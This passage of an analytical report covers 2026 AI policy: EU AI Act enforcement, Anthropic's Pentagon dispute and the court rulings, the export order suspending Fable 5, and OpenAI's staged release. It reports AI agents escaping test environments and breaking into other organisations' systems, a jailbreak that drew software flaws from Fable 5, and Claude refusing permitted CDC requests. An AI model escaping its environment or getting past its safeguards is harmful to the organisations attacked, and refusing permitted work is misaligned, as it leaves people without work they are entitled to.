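| Commission's power to fine the providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
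| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The long postponements, of sixteen months and a year, went to companies that build or use high-risk systems. Frontier labs got no extra time for the safety duties on their largest models. They may benefit indirectly, because a business that wants to screen job applicants with one of their models has longer to prepare. But the change does little to alter the labs' positions relative to one another.

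The campaign probably helped make a delay respectable, but the delay also happened because many governments were not ready to enforce the law. Yicai reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact. The amendment also tightened the Act in one respect, by banning, from December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent.

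### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A lab with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion, and losing access to the EU market might hurt it more. However, the unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

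The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. According to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office had moved away from a very cooperative style of supervision and now expected companies either to have signed the code or to be meeting the terms of its three chapters in another way. His firm represents AI providers before the regulators, so he saw the change at first hand but also has a commercial interest in the subject. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not say which companies had received them.

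In October the Commission confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's accidents, in which their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk (2026) recounts in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the labs had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

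Both labs had signed the code, so signing does not prevent the Commission from getting involved after a serious accident. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, called on the Commission to go further and use its full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what the labs say about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check. EU officials have begun to cite competition as a reason for stronger rules, warning that it is pushing labs to release powerful models without enough safety testing.

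On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The labs have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both accidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the accidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act covers internal research.

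## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms while rivals stood ready

Anthropic risked far more by refusing the US Defense Department's terms in February 2026 than Meta did by refusing to sign the EU's code of practice, which lost Meta some legal convenience but no customers. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department.

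### From contract talks to a government-wide ban

The fullest account of the negotiations is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defence customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always included the two prohibitions. The Pentagon had accepted these terms and, after 18 months of vetting, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

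In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

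Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

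Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms in a public statement on 26 February. Anthropic kept its prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. On its surveillance prohibition, it argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. The company also said that giving up the two prohibitions would erode its founding purpose.

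President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal determination on 3 March.

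### The government's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the department's case in a four-page memorandum. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. The department would then depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

He said the risk had grown during the negotiations. Anthropic had insisted on limits stricter than the law, asked for what he called an approval role in operations, and used the talks for publicity. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in an active operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object.

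The "approval role" referred to an offer Anthropic made in December 2025. According to Michael, the company said officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander could fairly object to having to call a supplier during an attack.

Hegseth argued more broadly that the president and the American people, not unelected technology executives, should determine how the armed forces operate. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a more careful version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he was concerned about the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military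 uses of it.

There had also been one actual malfunction, in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version, which had stricter safeguards. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. Still, the incident somewhat supports the worry that a cautious model might refuse an instruction at a bad moment.

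The claim about sabotage fared worse in court. Anthropic showed that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the department tests each new version before using it. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The government's lawyers said Anthropic was different because the department could no longer trust the company.

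The government's argument about control justifies finding another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed the government's right to do so. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, opens by accepting that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. The company objected to being punished beyond losing the work.

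### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had probably been talking before the deadline, since defence contracts are rarely negotiated within hours. xAI and Google also reached agreements with the department.

Hegseth's January order required any new AI contract to let the department use the model for every lawful purpose. Anthropic's terms would forbid some lawful uses. For example, if an agency can legally buy phone location records, it could use a capable model to combine them with other data into a profile of almost anyone in the country. An "any lawful use" clause permits this if no statute forbids it, whereas Anthropic's terms would rule it out as mass surveillance. The clause would also allow fully autonomous weapons where they are legal.

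OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In a memo to his staff that day, which The Information later published, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. He had a serious point if the layer was software that blocks certain requests. To comply with the clause, such software would have to allow all lawful uses, so it would not supply the protection Anthropic wanted, though it could still catch errors and plainly illegal requests.

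Anthropic's own protection was also weak, because its two prohibitions were only contractual and the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor stop a forbidden use. A working technical safeguard could in principle prevent some of those uses.

Amodei's memo is a competitor's account, written on the day he lost the customer, and on 5 March he publicly apologised for its tone while standing by the two prohibitions. Because it was a private document, though, it is better evidence of his thinking than a press release. It shows that he was watching OpenAI closely. He wrote that the department preferred OpenAI because Anthropic had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits. The memo came after the refusal, so it provides little evidence of whether rivals had affected his decision.

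Some of the rivals' employees took Anthropic's side. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies told the court that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief in the Washington appeals court on 13 March, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The briefs did not commit either company to anything, but they suggest that a lab taking over Anthropic's work could expect some discontent among its own staff.

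Google had especially mixed incentives. Anthropic disclosed in its brief that Google and Amazon each owned at least a tenth of its shares, so Anthropic's exclusion could bring Google defence work but also reduce the value of its investment.

### Whether a substitute made the refusal futile

A lab that refuses a customer's terms may achieve nothing if a rival will accept them. The customer gets a model anyway, and the lab loses money and any influence it had over how the customer uses AI. Hegseth made this kind of argument when he remarked that he had many other vendors. Rejecting Anthropic's terms was easier for him because other labs were ready to supply the department.

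Although rivals stood ready, the government acted as if Claude would be hard to replace. It threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which it would have had little reason to do if other companies could do the same work. The department gave itself six months to remove Claude, and negotiations continued after the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed his determination, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

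Anthropic became even harder for the government to do without when it announced its next model, Mythos, on 7 April. Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials were discussing how to work together on it. News reports that Lin cited said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. By then an injunction had suspended the California measures, which made this legally easier but did not require any agency to use the model.

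The department could therefore carry on with the substitutes without accepting Anthropic's terms, but they were not good enough for the government to lose interest in Anthropic. One would expect this when several labs' models are closely matched overall and a new release can put one of them ahead at a particular task.

The result might have been different if the labs had acted together. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two prohibitions, Hegseth would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or try to compel a supplier. By his account, no other vendor had raised the subject. A lab that shared Anthropic's concerns would have been taking the same risk alone if it refused the terms, and it could win the work Anthropic had lost if it signed. Besides commercial motives, the rivals' agreements may reflect their leaders' sincere belief that elected officials should decide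 how the military uses AI.

### Whether Anthropic could afford it

The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the feared loss was at least twenty times the contract's yearly value. Most of the lost revenue would have come from other customers, whom Hegseth had ordered to choose between Anthropic and the military.

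The dispute sent business to Anthropic's rivals, at least in the first month. After the order, more than a hundred businesses asked Anthropic about the consequences of dealing with the company. Defence contractors began to review their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to stop. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

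Lin suspended the measures in her case on 26 March, less than four weeks after the announcements, so Anthropic faced their full effect only briefly. The prediction of multiple billions was based on the measures staying in place. By September the company was saying that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Defense News. A company suing over its losses has reason to estimate them generously, and the figure Lin recorded in August was still a forecast.

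The dispute did not stop Anthropic from raising money. Even before its share sale, its cash and short-term investments came to more than 600 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement, so it could afford to lose the contract. A start-up that depended on defence work might not have survived a month of the contractor ban.

It is much less clear that refusing brought Anthropic customers or staff. Demand for its products was reportedly soaring in March, but that had many other possible causes, including Claude's quality. Its strong fundraising mainly shows what investors expected from the company as a whole. The briefs from rivals' employees show sympathy for Anthropic, which might help it recruit, but signing a brief is far easier than changing jobs. The evidence supports the view that a commercially strong lab can absorb the losses from refusing, but it doesn't establish that refusing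 helps its business.

Fear of rivals also doesn't explain well why Anthropic refused. Hegseth's clause was meant for every AI supplier, so the company put itself at a disadvantage by refusing the clause, not by accepting it. Amodei refused two days after hearing that others were ready to take the work. The simplest explanation is a sincere objection to the two uses. Anthropic's reputation for safety may also have mattered, since it helps the company attract researchers and cautious customers. That would be a long-term competitive motive, which conflicted with the immediate pressure to sign.

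### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March. Lin granted a preliminary injunction in San Francisco within 17 days, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse, the appeals court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during the war with Iran.

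The final rulings split in the same way.

| Measure | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies must stop using Anthropic's products | Trump's post of 27 February | Lin blocked it |
| Military contractors may do no business with Anthropic | Hegseth's post of 27 February | Lin blocked it |
| Exclusion from national security systems | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law | Lin struck it down on 27 August |
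| Exclusion from the department's supply chain | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September |

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth and Trump had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology, and Michael's memorandum cited the company's conduct in the press as a reason to distrust it. The officials had also announced the punishment on social media before completing the legally required procedure. Lin thought they would have quietly reached a deal after making a public example of the company. If she was right, other labs had reason to think it safer to argue with the department in private than in public.

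The D.C. Circuit rejected the charge of retaliation 2–1. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, explains the court's reading of the statute in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system, insert harmful functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the law covers only hostile acts, typically by foreign adversaries. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the ordinary meaning of "manipulate", which can simply mean to operate or control something skilfully. On that reading, the supplier's motive is irrelevant, and a model that declines lawful orders can be a supply-chain risk even if its maker has been open about the limits.

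Katsas also worried that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that he and Judge Neomi Rao had stressed how unpredictable such models are at the hearing in May. But this worry applies to every lab's models, and Lin had already recorded the government's concession that Claude was no worse than the rest.

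Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as protection against "nefarious actors" who use deception, and warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable. The ruling would let a defense secretary treat OpenAI or Google as Anthropic was treated if either tried to enforce its own limit against the department's wishes. That makes it riskier for any lab to follow Anthropic's example, whatever it privately thinks of the two uses.

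Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but Lin's contrary decision and Henderson's dissent also give the other judges reason to reconsider the ruling.

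By then the litigation had lasted more than eight months, longer than most labs have held the lead in AI. The early injunction probably helped Anthropic's business more than a final victory could have, because it lifted the contractor ban while customers were still deciding whether to leave.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe these disputes to investors before it sold shares to the public. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported on 2 October that Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that the government's actions and attitudes towards it could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation. By then the company had also been subject to the Commerce Department's June order on its newest models.

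The prospectus connects this risk to Anthropic's views as well as its products. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its warning that the company's position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Disproportionate action matters for competition because action against Anthropic alone would help OpenAI and Google. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also lists Amodei's reputation among the risks.

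Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and many describe events they think unlikely. These were less speculative than most, since the government had already acted against Anthropic twice that year. The company's huge commitments to buy compute also make it harder to refuse the government. It could do without $100 million a year from the Pentagon, but losing the businesses that Hegseth tried to turn away would be much harder.

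## The June 2026 limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models

In June 2026 a Commerce Department order took Anthropic's two newest models off the market for almost three weeks. It was the US government's second action against Anthropic that year, after the Pentagon targeted the company's contracts. Less than two weeks after the Commerce order, officials asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, and OpenAI agreed before launch. This was a request rather than a legal order, although the two labs were selling similar models to many of the same customers.

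### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for members of Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and could pass questions about hacking or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

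On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to point out flaws in software. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and supplies much of its computing power, so it stood to lose a lot from what followed. It may have been responding to a request, since a source told Politico that the government had asked for its opinion of the new model.

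Officials say they spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them up, and the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was needed, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

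Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that had been sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* notes that the models were unavailable in the United States as well as in France, Britain and Japan, so some reports are wrong to suggest that only users abroad lost access. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

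### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction and binds no other company. The requirement takes effect at once, without public rule-making. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the government had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the government had used export controls on a particular frontier model.

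Lutnick cited two legal provisions, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with how he used them. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order applied equally to an accountant in Canada, and Lutnick did not name a military use. The second, a statute, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the statute's consultation and public notice process. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them by the same standard.

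A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet involves an export at all. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But an Indian engineer in Ohio who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, while the model weights stay on the provider's servers. The Commerce Department's export bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

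The government's best reply is that a foreign lab with enough access to Fable 5 might copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on Fable 5's answers. Access could therefore amount to a slow release of the technology. The law review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations exclude that version from deemed exports.

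Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible. He thinks weights are plainly technology, so officials could bar Anthropic's foreign employees from handling them. Some outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count as controlled information. However, neither argument easily justifies cutting off every foreign user. To justify that, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous outputs from ordinary users, which Anthropic denied.

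### Whether Anthropic declined to act

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety and denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that White House officials also called the order a last resort. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Amodei on a call that he was making a bad decision.

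Both sides agree that officials asked for a withdrawal before they ordered one, and that Anthropic kept the models online. They disagree about what officials had told the company by then. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Amodei reportedly argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow. He may have meant that little needed fixing, and Sacks may have taken this as a refusal to fix the problem.

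Most of the public technical evidence favours Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who was shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions a system's defenders would ask. She thought the government's response was out of proportion.

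But the comparison with other models addresses only part of the government's concern. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not reach Mythos's level. A deep enough break in Fable's safeguards would give someone something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release, while breaking through GPT-5.5's safeguards would give them only GPT-5.5's abilities. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's demonstration did not go that deep, but officials may still have feared that the next one would.

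Officials also gave different accounts of what would have satisfied them. Sacks said Anthropic only had to patch the bypass. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. If the second official was right, Anthropic could not have ended the dispute that Friday with a patch.

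Other explanations for the order are inferences. Transformer thought the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export law because it was available. IAPP also thought the order probably focused on foreigners because of the law the government used. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme case of national security caution. Hegseth encouraged the view that it was an attack by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Semafor's sources said the White House suspected that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak, but Anthropic said officials never raised this suspicion with the company.

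The evidence that Anthropic resisted because of competitors is also thin. It had a commercial reason to keep a three-day-old product on sale, and Sacks accused it of acting on that reason, but its technical objection was strong enough to explain its conduct. Anthropic's public response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), cited a competitor's product, GPT-5.5, to show that the order was unnecessary, and did not ask the government to restrict GPT-5.5 as well. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all frontier labs from releasing new models.

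### The terms of release

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials in person on 15 June. Amodei kept a low profile, and people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that this reduced friction. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick instead.

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restriction in a letter to Anthropic. He let it provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the order. Mythos 5, the more capable version, came back first because Anthropic could control who used it.

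The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic described its promises in more detail:

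- It would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and lend them technical staff during the tests.
- It would quickly tell them about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the repairs.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing.
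- It would work with other labs on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of what Anthropic promised continued earlier work, since it had been testing models with the government for nearly two years. The compute was potentially the biggest sacrifice, because a lab can't train its next model on chips it has lent to officials. Anthropic did not say how much compute it would provide.

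Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique Amazon had found. It said the classifier worked in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that the model had become worse since its first release. This was a lasting drawback of the order, though perhaps a small one.

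Anthropic opposed the order, which applied to it alone, but supported regulation of all frontier developers. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei called for mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research two days before the company received Lutnick's letter. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic again asked for binding rules, "applied equally across frontier model developers". This preference is consistent with both concern about its competitive position and a sincere belief that all frontier models need outside tests.

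### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic negotiated. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to start with a limited preview, in which a small group of approved customers would get the model before general release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

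OpenAI had been discussing the release of GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the order to Anthropic, and the White House had been able to preview what the model could do. Even so, Lutnick warned Sam Altman on 24 June not to proceed without approval from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Anthropic had told officials about Fable 5 before launching it and heard no objection, but the government still issued its order, so OpenAI had reason to get explicit approval from every relevant office.

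Altman told his staff the same day that a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to a person familiar with the meeting who spoke to The Information. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would approve access "customer by customer" and that OpenAI had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model". He wrote that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

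The preview began on 26 June with Sol, the most capable version, and two cheaper ones. OpenAI first gave access to 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). Its public explanation was much the same as the one Altman had given his staff. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) called the preview a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the default, because the process kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

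OpenAI's staff then worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer officials' questions. On 7 July it announced that all three versions would go on general release on 9 July, and they did. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted."

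The official was right that OpenAI had not needed a licence, but in practice the company shared the names of its proposed customers, the government responded, and OpenAI waited. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that critics worry an informal system with no published criteria or appeals lets officials favour some companies over others.

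Altman's explanation is unusually good evidence of motive, because he gave it to his employees before the public announcement and the company repeated it. It shows that OpenAI accepted a short delay to avoid a longer one, but not that it did so out of fear of rivals, since even a company with no competitors would want to sell a finished product soon. The link to competition came from Axios' reporters, who wrote that labs were racing one another and Chinese open-weight developers. That inference is reasonable given how short labs' leads are, but Altman didn't make it in his reported remarks.

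OpenAI also had another reason to accept a preview, since it planned to keep testing the model's safeguards during that time, including with outside specialists. Labs sometimes limit a release without any government request, as Anthropic had done with Mythos in April. OpenAI might therefore have spent some of the two weeks testing anyway, though its objection to the process suggests it would have preferred a faster launch.

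### The June executive order

OpenAI described its preview as a stopgap until officials finished a formal review process. On 2 June, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5, President Trump had ordered them to create one. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft of the order in late May. Officials had been arguing over how restrictive and how mandatory the testing should be.

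The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, the agencies also had to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to those models for up to 30 days.

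Under the order, the 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom it would choose together with the government. The public would get the model after that, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. A lab that used the whole 30 days and then ran a preview as long as OpenAI's would wait about six weeks before public release, almost as long as the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index.

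Trump's executive order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, but it leaves agencies' existing powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore use its export powers against Anthropic ten days later without violating the order. Some reporters still saw the action as a reversal. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) said the government had promised not to create a licensing regime and then created one, though the legal promise was narrower than that. A lab that took "voluntary" to mean it could safely launch without approval would have misjudged its position.

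### Why neither lab sued or moved

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, so it was willing to sue the government. It has not explained publicly why it didn't sue over Fable 5, though it said on 12 June that it was working to restore access as soon as possible.

A lawsuit would probably not have been faster than negotiation. Anthropic's injunction against the Pentagon's measures took 17 days. At that pace, a suit filed on 12 June would have succeeded on 29 June, one day before the Commerce Department lifted the controls. The outcome was also uncertain because the two courts in the Pentagon dispute had ruled in opposite ways on Anthropic's first requests. The weaknesses in Lutnick's legal argument might have helped Anthropic in court, and another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June. But even after a victory, Anthropic would still have needed officials'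 cooperation for its next model, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI had much less to challenge, because officials had made a request and the White House maintained that the company could release the model whenever it liked. But if OpenAI had launched, it would have risked a letter like Anthropic's. A person familiar with the first episode had predicted to Axios that companies would not "screw with the White House" afterward. OpenAI's conduct fits that prediction, although its talks with the government had started earlier.

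Moving abroad would have made no sense as a response to either limit, because relocating could take a year or more and the restrictions lasted 19 and 13 days. Anthropic also could not legally have taken the restricted models with it without a licence. Its public summary of the order mentioned only access by foreigners, but Lutnick's letter also required a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide". An Austrian minister invited Anthropic to Europe that month, but the company would have needed Lutnick's permission to send Fable 5 there.

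### What each lost

Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, from the evening of 12 June until 1 July. Customers outside the preview waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. A lab's model typically spends seven weeks at the top of Epoch's index, and the two delays equal roughly two fifths and a quarter of that time, respectively.

Each limit also affected the other lab's position. The table shows how long Fable 5 would have been on general sale before GPT-5.6 under different combinations of these limits. It assumes OpenAI would have made GPT-5.6 generally available on 26 June if the government had not asked it to wait.

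| Limits in force | Days Fable 5 was on general sale before GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 17 |
| Only the request to OpenAI | 30 |
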